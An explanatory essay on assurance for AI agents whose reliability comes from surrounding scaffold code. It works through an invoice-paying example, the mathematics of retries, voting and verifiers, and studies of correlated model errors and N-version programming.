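# Assuring AI systems whose reliability comes from the scaffold around the model

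## Models, scaffolds and assurance cases

A large language model is a trained neural network that takes in text and returns text. On its own it keeps no memory between calls and cannot act on anything. Products that use such a model to do a job, like fixing software or paying bills, put ordinary code around it. The code chooses what text the model receives, carries out the actions its replies call for, checks results, tries again after an error and ends the run. The trained network alone is the *model*. The *scaffold* is everything around it that turns its outputs into a working system: prompts, tools, memory, retries, checks and workflow code.

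A customer sees only what the model and the scaffold do together. If the product rarely makes mistakes, the cause may be the model, the scaffold or the fit between them. Anyone who has to vouch for the product needs to know which, because either part can change without the other. *Assurance* is the disciplined practice of vouching for a system. Engineers developed it for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, and some of them now want to apply it to AI.

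### Compound systems and the words for their parts

The term *compound AI system* comes from *The shift from models to compound AI systems* by Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, first published in February 2024 on the blog of Berkeley's AI research laboratory. Such a system does its task through several interacting parts, at least one of them a model. The other parts may be further model calls, a search engine or a program that runs code. One of the article's examples was AlphaCode 2, a Google system that generated up to a million candidate programs for a contest problem and then filtered them.

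Zaharia and colleagues argued for such systems partly on cost. In their hypothetical example, the best model solves 30% of coding contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise this to 35%, while sampling the existing model many times and testing each sample might raise it to 80%. A model's knowledge also stops at its training data, so fresh facts and access rules have to come from outside it, and applications differ in how much they can spend on an answer. The reason most relevant to assurance is that training influences a model but can hardly ever guarantee that it will avoid a given behaviour, whereas a system can filter the model's output. They also warned that adding a content filter to a chatbot can create security risks that the chatbot alone did not have, and that warning has held up.

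It was already hard to tell how much of a score was due to the model and how much to the code around it. At launch, Google reported that its Gemini model scored 90.04% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, using a procedure that sampled 32 answers per question. With a plain prompt containing five worked examples, Gemini scored 83.7% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, so which model looked better depended on the procedure used.

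By 2026 people commonly called that code the *harness*, but they used the word loosely. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) traces the word from a knight's armour to a draught horse's tack, then to the scripts that run software tests, and finally to the layer around a model. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines the harness as everything except the model and calls "scaffold" a near-synonym. Where it separates the two, the scaffold is the structural code and the harness is the product that ships with it. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) instead uses "scaffolding" for what the model works from, such as its instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model. A third proposal uses "scaffold" for what comes before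 the run and "harness" for what operates during it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) rejects that division because running agents keep reassembling their own prompts and tools.

None of these distinctions helps much with assurance, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "agent harness (or scaffold)" as one thing. "Scaffold" is the safer word because "harness" can be confused with *evaluation harness*, which tests a whole agent by running it on tasks and scoring it.

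Macedo's own definition of a harness is stricter than "everything except the model". It requires a reasoning-action-observation loop, a tool interface, active management of what the model receives, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. A fixed sequence of model calls lacks the loop, so it is not a harness under this definition. It can still make a weak model dependable, though, so it counts as a scaffold for assurance purposes.

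Scaffolds vary widely in size. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest that Barbaste and colleagues examined, has about 100 lines of code. Its reported scores on a standard software-repair benchmark are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, though the models and dates differ. Barbaste and colleagues interpret the extra code in larger scaffolds as mostly providing safety, error recovery and cost control. Models can also be hard to separate from their scaffolds. Gertler and colleagues note that developers now train models together with particular scaffolds, so a network's weights may already be fitted to the code that will surround it.

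### One invoice, ten steps

Take a company that uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. For each invoice the agent has to:

1. read the supplier, invoice number, amount and bank account off the document;
2. find the supplier in the company's records;
3. find the purchase order;
4. match the invoice against the order, line by line;
5. confirm from the delivery records that the goods arrived;
6. make sure that nobody has already paid this invoice;
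7. work out the amount due after tax and discounts;
8. choose the account in the books that bears the cost;
9. draw up the payment order;
10. submit the payment and record it.

Each step depends on the ones before, so a wrong supplier at step 2 spoils everything that follows. Suppose the model has one try per step, with nothing to check it, and gets each step right 95% of the time when the earlier steps were right. It then gets the whole invoice right with probability 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.60, and mishandles about 40 invoices in 100. To get 99 in 100 right by improving the model alone, the developer would have to raise its accuracy at each step to about 99.9%.

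For example, a packaging firm emails an invoice for 4,200 euros. Before the model does anything, the scaffold picks up the email, extracts the text of the attachment and assembles the context, meaning all the text the model will receive: instructions, the invoice and a list of available tools. The model returns the supplier's name, the amount and the account number. It then returns a structured request to search the purchase orders, which the scaffold runs because the model cannot. The database times out, so the scaffold sends the query again and adds the result to the next prompt without mentioning the timeout.

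At step 7 the model wrongly returns 42,000 euros. A few lines of code compare this with the purchase order and send the discrepancy back to the model, which then returns 4,200. The bank account on the invoice also differs from the one on file. A rule in the scaffold holds any payment to a new account until a person approves it, so the invoice waits while a clerk telephones the supplier. She approves the payment, and the scaffold submits it, writes the record and stops. If the model had kept returning wrong amounts, a limit of three attempts would have stopped the run earlier and left the invoice in the clerk's queue.

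The model read, matched and calculated, and the scaffold handled everything else, including catching a tenfold overpayment. But some parts of a scaffold constrain the model more than others. The company could have relied on a prompt instruction to "get approval for new bank accounts". Gertler and colleagues classify such text as operational knowledge, which the model receives but nothing enforces. The rule that held the payment was code, so it works whether or not the model follows its instructions. Gertler and colleagues also distinguish permissions from *sandboxing*, the technical boundary on what a program can reach. A sandbox that limits an agent to the payment system does not stop it from paying the wrong firm.

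### Correct, reliable, safe

*Correctness* is a property of a single output, such as a payment that went to the right account for the right amount. It is judged by the state of the world afterwards. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent's last message says the flight is booked, but the test is whether the reservation exists in the database. An output can also match the written rules and still be incorrect. Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) set out the field's standard vocabulary in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. In that vocabulary, a service can fail because it departs from its specification or because the specification described the job badly. A payment that matches a mistaken purchase order fails in the second way.

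*Reliability* means that, over many outputs, a system is right at a known rate under stated conditions. The conditions are part of the claim. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did not fail, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. Likewise, the company can infer little about handwritten foreign invoices from a success rate measured on typed domestic ones.

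A single success rate can also hide whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "reliability" more broadly, to include consistency between runs, robustness to small disturbances and an agent's ability to predict its own failures. Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes by running each task many times, computing (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the success rate on that task, and averaging over tasks. Two invoice agents could each get 60% right and score very differently. If one always succeeds on the same 60 invoices in 100 and always fails on the other 40, it scores 1. If the other has a 60% chance of success on every invoice, it scores 0.04. The company can send the invoices the first agent gets wrong to a clerk once it knows which they are, but it has to check all of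 the second agent's work. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

*Safety* means no unacceptable harm, and a system can be reliable without being safe, or the reverse. Leveson's example of a reliable but unsafe system is a chemical plant that makes its product without interruption while releasing toxic material into its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of a train that halts when something in it fails. If it halted every week, it would be unreliable, but nobody would be hurt. An invoice agent that passes half its work to a clerk because figures look odd is unreliable and safe in the same sense. If an agent pays nearly every invoice correctly but now and then sends all the money in the company's account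 to a fraudster, it is reliable but unsafe, like the chemical plant.

For this reason, averages are a poor way to measure safety. Rabanser and colleagues score safety as 1 minus the product of the probability of breaking a rule and the average severity of the breach, and they keep this score out of their overall reliability figure so that averaging does not hide rare disasters. The score still has some of the same problem. An agent that commits the most severe kind of breach (severity 1) on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, as does one that commits a minor breach (severity 0.25) on 4% of tasks, though few companies would regard the two as equivalent.

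Safety also can't be judged from the parts alone. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its software mistook a spurious signal from the unfolding legs for touchdown and shut off the engines. The legs behaved normally and the software did what its specification required. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) conclude in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that examining one valve can show how reliable the valve is, but not whether the plant is safe. A part may be harmless in one system and dangerous in another, and the same is true of models. A model that misreads 4,200 as 42,000 does little damage when it drafts summaries for a clerk, but a lot when a payment tool acts on its output.

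### The assurance case

Bloomfield and Rushby call a system *assured* when there are good reasons to believe that it will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so only very rarely, with a number on "rarely" such as once in a million uses. An *assurance case* sets those reasons out. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. People call it a *safety case* when the claim is about safety. A full case has a hierarchy of claims, each resting on smaller ones or directly on evidence. For the invoice agent, the top of it might read:

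- Claim: in its present configuration (one model version in one scaffold version, with fixed settings), the agent sends a wrong payment on at most one invoice in 10,000.
- Argument: only the payment code can release money, and it does so when supplier, amount and account match approved records or when a clerk has approved the difference, so a model error reaches the bank only if the code or the clerk misses it.
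- Evidence: a review of the payment code, and a replay of 30,000 randomly chosen past invoices, with the clerks taking part, in which no wrong payment went out.

The replay uses 30,000 invoices because, if the true rate of wrong payments were one in 10,000, a run that long without an error would happen only about 5% of the time. Such a run is evidence of a lower rate only if the replayed invoices resemble future ones and the people scoring the replay can recognise a wrong payment.

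Testing alone cannot provide enough evidence about rarer failures. Regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that *n* hours of testing without a failure, with no other knowledge of the system, give only about even odds of another *n* hours without one. A billion hours is around 115,000 years, so aircraft makers also argue from design. They examine how the system works, show why it should contain few faults or none, and use tests to support that reasoning.

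This way of arguing came from industries that could not wait for accidents to happen. Railways needed signalling rules to keep two trains off the same track, and engineers later built those rules into mechanical interlocks and then into computers. After the Second World War, nuclear power and civil aviation had to persuade a doubtful public that they were safe, and formal methods of safety engineering developed largely in response. The strongest assurance cases are still modelled on those for flight control and nuclear shutdown systems.

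In all those cases, someone understands the critical parts in detail. Bloomfield and Rushby think such understanding is at present infeasible for neural networks, which is one position in a dispute about what assurance should cover. A competent programmer can, however, read the invoice agent's payment code in an afternoon. The replay of 30,000 invoices tested that code against the particular mistakes this model makes, with clerks backing up both, so it did not test either part by itself. Without the code and the clerks, the same model would have got about 12,000 of those invoices wrong. If the model alone would fail and the system does not, what has the company shown to be dependable?

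## Retries, voting and splitting a task into steps

The invoice agent mishandles 40 invoices in 100 because it has to get ten steps right in a row. If each step succeeds with probability *p* once the earlier ones have succeeded, a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. At 95% per step, a chain of 50 steps would succeed about 8% of the time. A scaffold can counter this decay by calling the same model more than once per step. How well this works depends on whether the model's errors are independent across calls or the same mistake each time.

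### Retries and votes

If the scaffold may call the model up to *k* times and the tries are independent, at least one is right with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Three tries at each step would bring the invoice agent to 99.9% over all ten steps, but three tries at the whole invoice would bring it only to about 94%, because every new attempt must get all ten steps right.

Both figures assume that something can recognise the right try. At step 7 the scaffold can more or less do this, since the amount due should agree with the purchase order. At step 8, nothing in the company's records may settle which account bears the cost of a one-off repair, and three tries may just produce three answers. *Toward a reliability theory of AI compound systems* puts the distinction in terms of AND and OR. Extra steps that must all succeed lower reliability, while extra alternatives raise it only if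 the scaffold has a trustworthy way to select among them. (An imperfect check gives smaller gains, and retrying step 10 could pay the supplier twice.)

When the scaffold can't check an answer, it can call the model several times and take a vote. With three votes and a majority rule, a step goes wrong only if at least two votes are wrong, so if errors are independent, a step the model gets right 95% of the time comes out right 99.3% of the time. Calling the model until one answer leads every other by *k* votes takes fewer calls for the same reliability.

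The success rate of this rule has a short derivation. Assume only two candidate answers, the right one with probability *p* and a single wrong one with probability 1 − *p*. This is the worst case, because all the wrong votes pile up on one rival. A sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead contains some number *a* of wrong votes and *a* + *k* right ones, so its probability is *p*<sup>*a*+*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*a*</sup>. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins, with probability *p*<sup>*a*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*a*+*k*</sup>. The second probability is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup> times the first, whatever *a* is. The same ratio therefore holds between the total chances of a wrong and a right result, and the right answer wins with probability

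1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

For the invoice agent, with independent errors and 95% accuracy per call, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule at each step | Average calls per step | Invoices right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One try | 1 | 59.9% |
| Majority of three | 3 | 93.0% |
| Majority of five | 5 | 98.8% |
| First answer to lead by three | 3.3 | 99.9% |
| Up to three tries with a perfect check | 1.05 | 99.9% |

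The lead rule does better than a fixed majority because it makes extra calls only where the votes disagree. A perfect check gets the same result with a third of the calls. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical treatment of these combinations, likewise finds that verification beats voting by orders of magnitude when a check can tell right answers from wrong ones.

The lead rule also works well for very long tasks. With a million steps at *p* = 0.99, a single try per step has no realistic chance of finishing without an error. A lead of three leaves about one step in 970,000 wrong, which gives a 36% chance. A lead of four leaves about one in 96 million wrong and raises the chance to 99%. Each additional vote of lead multiplies the odds of getting a step right by 99, so a task 99 times as long needs only one more vote of lead for about the same chance of success.

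### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this rule on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models that had to produce the whole solution themselves usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but with more disks their success rate fell steeply to zero.

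The new system, MAKER, made separate calls for every move. Each prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position and the method to follow: if the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The model, OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-mini, returned the next move and the resulting position. The scaffold accepted the first move-and-position pair to lead by three votes. It also discarded replies longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words) or wrongly formatted, because those were more often wrong.

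Splitting the task this finely reduces the cost of voting. Two replies count as votes for the same answer only if they match exactly, and if each move is right with probability *p*, a reply that covers *m* moves is entirely right with probability *p*<sup>*m*</sup>. In Meyerson and colleagues' cost model, the cost grows roughly as 1/*p*<sup>*m*−1</sup>. At 99% accuracy per move, 100 moves per call would cost about 2.7 times as much as one move per call, and 1,000 moves per call about 23,000 times as much.

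The team chose its model by measuring error rates on a sample of moves. The cost table in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* lists gpt-4.1-mini with an error rate of 0.22% per move and a projected cost of $3,500. At that error rate, the formula above gives about a 99% chance of a clean run with a lead of three votes. The reasoning model o3-mini made slightly fewer errors but would have cost $9,400. Among the proprietary models, gpt-4.1-nano was the cheapest per token, but it got 36% of moves wrong, so it would have needed a lead of 29 votes and cost $41,900.

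The full run made no errors, but one clean run is weak evidence for the 99% figure, since a system that succeeds half the time would also have a clean run half the time. The vote counts are better evidence, because the number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the third round, as the theory predicts. The team had also run the model twice on the same 10,000 moves and found none that it got wrong both times. That test was weak because each run would have contained only about 22 errors. If one error in ten had repeated, the test would still have had about a 10% chance of finding no repeats.

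Some errors did repeat. Without the filter for long and malformed replies, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than if errors had been independent. Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model mistook the first disk on one list for the top one. Those replies contained the same illegal move but different resulting positions, so their votes went to two candidates, which may have helped the right answer win.

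The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The prompt supplies a procedure that always works, so the model only has to carry it out. Every move has one right answer, which makes votes easy to count and lets the team measure accuracy in advance. A few short lists describe the whole state of the puzzle, and nearly all the moves are equally hard. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a dozen lines of ordinary code would also solve the puzzle, but their aim was to test long execution. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the announcement by Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan" and leaves planning and idea generation for later.

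Some steps in paying an invoice are like this, such as matching line items, but others are not, such as deciding which account to charge. The steps also differ in difficulty, and Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, show how much that matters. They tested the lead-by-three rule on a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of *n* pieces change places in (*n* + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 moves. Again, the prompt contained the optimal strategy and each call made one move. With OpenAI's o4-mini, the system solved 76% of puzzles at size 11, 16% at size 12 and none at size 13, which takes only 195 moves.

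The cause was a few hard moves. In the Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8% on every move that Pushkin and Abbé measured. In Checkers Jumping, most moves were nearly free of errors, but from size 12 upwards the model got a few moves wrong more than half the time. When the right answer has less than a 50% chance on each call, voting lowers accuracy, and requiring a larger lead lowers it further. If the chance is 40%, requiring a lead of three votes selects the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it less than 2% of the time. Each call receives only the current position, so no later call can detect and correct the mistake.

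### Programs and models that fail together

In *N-version programming*, which engineers used long before language models, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority result. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong on the same input. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs for its slats and flaps, although it disconnected the system when they disagreed instead of taking a vote.

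In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simple anti-missile system that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran it on a million more and checked its answers against those of a heavily tested reference program.

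Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, several students checked whether three points lay on a line but forgot one of the two possible arrangements. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a shared classroom does not explain the pattern.

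Knight and Leveson had studied only one small problem, and they were careful not to overstate their result. It meant that voting might improve reliability less than the theory predicted, not that it made no difference. Supporters of N-version programming still attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that these critics misdescribed it.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. These failed together on 429 of a million tests, against an expected 115. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. They computed the circle through three points, but the specification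 called for the smallest circle containing them, which is not always the same circle.

Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to an average of 131 for a group of three, taken over all 17,296 possible groups. These averages somewhat overstate the benefit of voting, because one bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and the two other programs in its group always outvote it if they are sound. The worst groups still failed 419 times, which is also the number of tests on which programs failed together within each of the three languages. Voting therefore seems to have removed the failures unique to one program and kept the shared ones.

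*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study, covering 224 programming problems and twelve models. Majority votes among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, that share fell to 24%. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, where a designer would most want a second opinion.

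Models also give the same wrong answers outside programming. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at 71 models on a public leaderboard of four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions in that study, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a vote among all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

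*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes everyone's forecasts wrong, but the typical correlation among human forecasters is only 0.1 to 0.3.

The evidence conflicts on whether better models make more varied mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies. But Nogueira and colleagues found that in code, the failures of strong models overlapped less with those of other models. Pushkin and Abbé likewise found that different models failed on largely different moves. The type of task may explain part of the conflict, since a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, and one of them is often much more plausible than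 the rest. The company therefore can't assume that models from three suppliers will make independent errors on its invoices.

Even measuring how often pairs of models fail together can underestimate how often all of them fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that a vote, or any other rule that ends by picking one model's answer, must fail when every model is wrong. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 8%. But an integrator who relied on the pairwise figures would probably have expected too much from adding more models.

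### Random and systematic errors

A *random* error occurs on only some calls with the same input, because the model's replies vary. A *systematic* error occurs on all or nearly all of them. Repeating the call removes random errors but not systematic ones.

Even a few systematic errors limit how reliable a vote can become. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this with nine voters and a "shared failure" state that sometimes affects all of them at once. Suppose the invoice agent uses nine calls to vote on each step, and each call still has a 5% error rate. If all the errors are random, the majority is wrong about once in 30,000 steps, and the agent mishandles about 3 invoices in 10,000. If instead something misleads all nine calls in the same way on 1% of steps, and the remaining errors are random, each call is still right 95% of the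 time. But the majority is now wrong on 1% of steps, and the agent mishandles about 960 invoices in 10,000. Adding more voters would hardly change that figure. The shared errors also can't be detected from disagreement between the votes, because all nine calls agree on those steps.

The same distinction applies to the two agents in the discussion of consistency, which both got 60% of invoices right. One always fails on the same invoices, so voting can't improve it. The other has a 60% chance of getting any given invoice right. If the scaffold ran that agent on each invoice until one result led by ten votes, it would get 98% right, using about 48 runs per invoice. The overall success rate is the same for both agents, so a developer who wants to know how much voting will help should run the same inputs several times and look at the results for each input separately.

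Real models make both kinds of error. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) finds that declining accuracy on long tasks, including a version of the Towers of Hanoi with shuffled disk labels, fits an accumulation of small random errors, which suit voting well. Voting is less suited to the hard moves in Checkers Jumping, where Pushkin and Abbé got further by changing what they asked the model for. When the votes on a move disagreed, their scaffold had the model work out eight moves at a time from the current and previous positions, then used those longer replies to vote on the disputed move. With this method o4-mini solved puzzles up to size 13. Not every change helps this much. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, rewording the prompt made almost no difference to which tests a program failed, while switching to another model made some difference.

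None of this helps when the error arises before the model is called. If the software that extracts text from the invoice turns 4,200 euros into 42,000, all nine calls will receive the wrong figure, even if each goes to a model from a different company. Comparing the result with the purchase order can reveal the error, because the 4,200 on the purchase order reached the company by another route.

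## Verifiers and their errors

A perfect check would take the invoice agent from 60% to 99.9% with hardly any extra calls, but few real checks are perfect. A *verifier* is any part of a system that checks whether an output is correct. It may be a few lines of code that compare an amount with a purchase order, a set of software tests, a proof checker or another model. A verifier can pass a wrong output or flag a correct one, and correcting an output that was already right may introduce an error.

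### Four numbers

Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, describes a loop of checking and correcting by four numbers:

- the *catch rate* *c*, the share of real errors that the verifier flags;
- the *fix rate* *r*, the share of flagged errors that the system then repairs;
- the *false-alarm rate* *f*, the share of correct outputs that the verifier flags as wrong;
- the *breakage rate* *b*, the share of false alarms after which the correction breaks good work.

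Suppose the model gets a step right with probability *p*. A right step ends up wrong only if the verifier flags it and the correction breaks it, so it survives with probability 1 − *fb*. A wrong step ends up right only if the verifier catches the error and the system repairs it, which has probability *cr*. Adding the two ways of reaching a right result gives the new accuracy per step:

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*.

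This is higher than *p* only when (1 − *p*)*cr* is greater than *pfb*, that is, when the loop repairs more steps than it breaks.

The invoice agent has an accuracy per step of *p* = 0.95, so it gets about 60% of invoices right over ten steps. Adding a verifier with a catch rate of 0.20, a fix rate of 0.75 and no false alarms raises accuracy per step to 0.9575 and the share of correct invoices to about 65%. With a catch rate of 0.90, that share rises to about 85%. At that point, there is more to gain from improving repairs than from improving detection. Catching every error would raise the share to 88%, but repairing every error it already catches would raise it to 95%.

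Even a low false alarm rate can cancel out a check's benefit, because the model gets 19 steps right for every one it gets wrong. If half of all false alarms introduce an error, the check with a catch rate of 0.20 stops helping once it flags 1.6% of correct steps. For a model that gets 99% of steps right, the limit is 0.3%, so a check that helps a weaker model can harm a better one.

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a coding agent that submitted one patch per problem solved 32.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. When a verifier model discarded patches it scored below a threshold, the agent solved only 25.1%, because the verifier rejected almost a quarter of the correct patches and the agent had nothing to submit in their place. If only solved problems count, the verifier made the results worse. The invoice company might accept a similar loss,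 since it would rather leave an invoice in the clerk's queue than send a wrong payment.

### The Leni study

The values 0.20, 0.75 and 0 come from Dastidar's July 2026 study of Leni, a business-analysis agent. Dastidar founded and runs the company that makes Leni. The study is unusual because it counts what a production check caught and missed, and separates the check's contribution from that of the rest of the scaffold.

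For spreadsheet tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 edits a workbook and saves it. The software library it uses stores formulas without calculating them, so the model cannot read their results. The scaffold recalculates the workbook in LibreOffice, a free office program, and reads the values back through separate code. A small model of about four billion parameters, trained for this job, compares the values with the user's request and flags discrepancies. Opus then tries to repair them. The loop runs at most twice.

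The test was SpreadsheetBench Verified, a set of 400 tasks in which a single wrong cell in the answer area means failure.

| Configuration | Tasks right |
| --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 with a three-line prompt | 80.25% |
| With Leni's prompts and scaffold, but not the recalculation check | 89.75% |
| With the recalculation check as well | 91.25% |

Of the 11 points, 9.5 came from the structure around the model and 1.5, or six tasks, came from the check. The first figure is an entry on the benchmark's public leaderboard, and the company did not rerun it under its own conditions.

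The small model checked results from 397 tasks. It passed 389, of which 357 were right and 32 wrong, and flagged eight. All eight were real errors, and Opus repaired six. The catch rate was therefore 8/40 and the fix rate 6/8. None of the 357 correct results was flagged, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below 1%. The catch and fix rates rest on few cases, and the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 35%. The study also mentions 26 tasks that went through a second round after the agent changed its work, but does not explain how this fits with only eight flags.

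Correcting the errors that the verifier missed could add as many as 8 points, while correcting the two that it caught but Opus failed to repair would add half a point.

Dastidar also gave the small model's job to Opus, so the model that wrote the workbook also checked it. The number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. Dastidar takes this to suggest that a model tends to rationalise its own work, and that a check is valuable because the checker is independent. The evidence is thin, because the comparison was a single internal run and the difference was four tasks in 400, or one percentage point. Dastidar regards differences under about three points as unresolved. Nobody tried a large model from another company as the checker, so independence may matter less than the small model's special training.

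The other two benchmarks add less evidence. On GAIA, a set of questions that need long chains of tool use, the full system scored 75.2%, against an internal estimate of about 60% for the model with minimal tools, and the check contributed roughly one point. On 100 questions built on invented premises, Leni with Opus rejected 97% of the premises and Opus alone rejected 87%, but the check was the whole scaffold in that test, so its effect can't be separated from the scaffold's. The study is a vendor's evaluation of its own product, each ablation (a test with one part removed or swapped) was run only once, and nobody has replicated the results. But the company published its run records, including unfavourable ones, and used the study to correct an earlier GAIA figure that had mixed single attempts with the best of several.

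### Why retrying has a ceiling

A scaffold can also discard any output the verifier flags and have the model try again until one passes. This would eventually succeed on any task the model can sometimes do if no wrong output ever passed, but if some do, the success rate has a limit that more retries can't raise.

Suppose 10% of tries are right and the verifier passes all of these, but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 tries, 100 right ones and 45 wrong ones pass, so only 69% of accepted answers are right. More tries do not change this proportion. They only make it more likely that something passes:

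| Tries allowed | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| 5 | 37% | 17% | 46% |
| 20 | 66% | 30% | 4% |
| No limit | 69% | 31% | 0% |

The wrong answers are the safety concern. The system usually delivers nothing when it has only one try, but if it can retry without limit, nearly a third of the time it delivers a wrong answer that the verifier has approved.

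Iyengar proves the general formula. If *s* is the chance that a single try passes, the chance of ending with a right answer after at most *N* tries is the ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The ceiling is easiest to see in odds. For an accepted answer, the odds of being right are

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*)/(1 − *c*).

In the example, the odds are 1/9 × 20, or about 2.2 to 1, so 69% of accepted answers are right. To raise that to 99%, the verifier would have to catch 99.9% of wrong attempts. The invoice agent starts from odds of 19 to 1 at each step, so the same 95% catch rate would let it get up to 97% of invoices right. With Leni's catch rate of 0.20, it would get only 66% right even with unlimited retries at every step, barely more than the 65% it gets with one attempt at correction.

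Weak, cheap models cannot always match strong ones by retrying until their programs pass a set of tests, although many researchers in 2024 hoped they could. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this on two sets of short programming problems, using the problems' original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to establish which programs were correct. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. For many models this share was so large that no number of retries could match a single try by GPT-4o.

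They also set a penalty for wrong answers. When the penalty for accepting a wrong program was four times the value of a right one, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models they compared. When the penalty was high enough, the best policy was not to try at all. Part of the reason is that tasks differ in difficulty. A model solves the easy ones within a few tries, so those that need many tries are mostly hard, and on hard tasks a pass is more likely to be false. The invoice scaffold's limit of three attempts is a safety measure for the same reason. The best limit varied, though, and for some model families it was much higher when the penalty was low.

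Iyengar repeated part of this work with 17 models and found what looks like the opposite pattern. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because one concerns the share of wrong programs that pass and the other the share of passing programs that are wrong. GPT-4o writes few wrong programs, but they are presumably near misses, which a short set of tests can easily miss. Vicuna's wrong programs mostly fail immediately, but it writes so many that the few false passes still make up a large part of everything that passes. The same tests had a catch rate of 98.5% with one model and 69% with the other, so a catch rate describes a verifier together with a particular model. For verifiers that give a score instead of a pass or fail, Iyengar could remove the effect by resetting the pass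 mark for each model.

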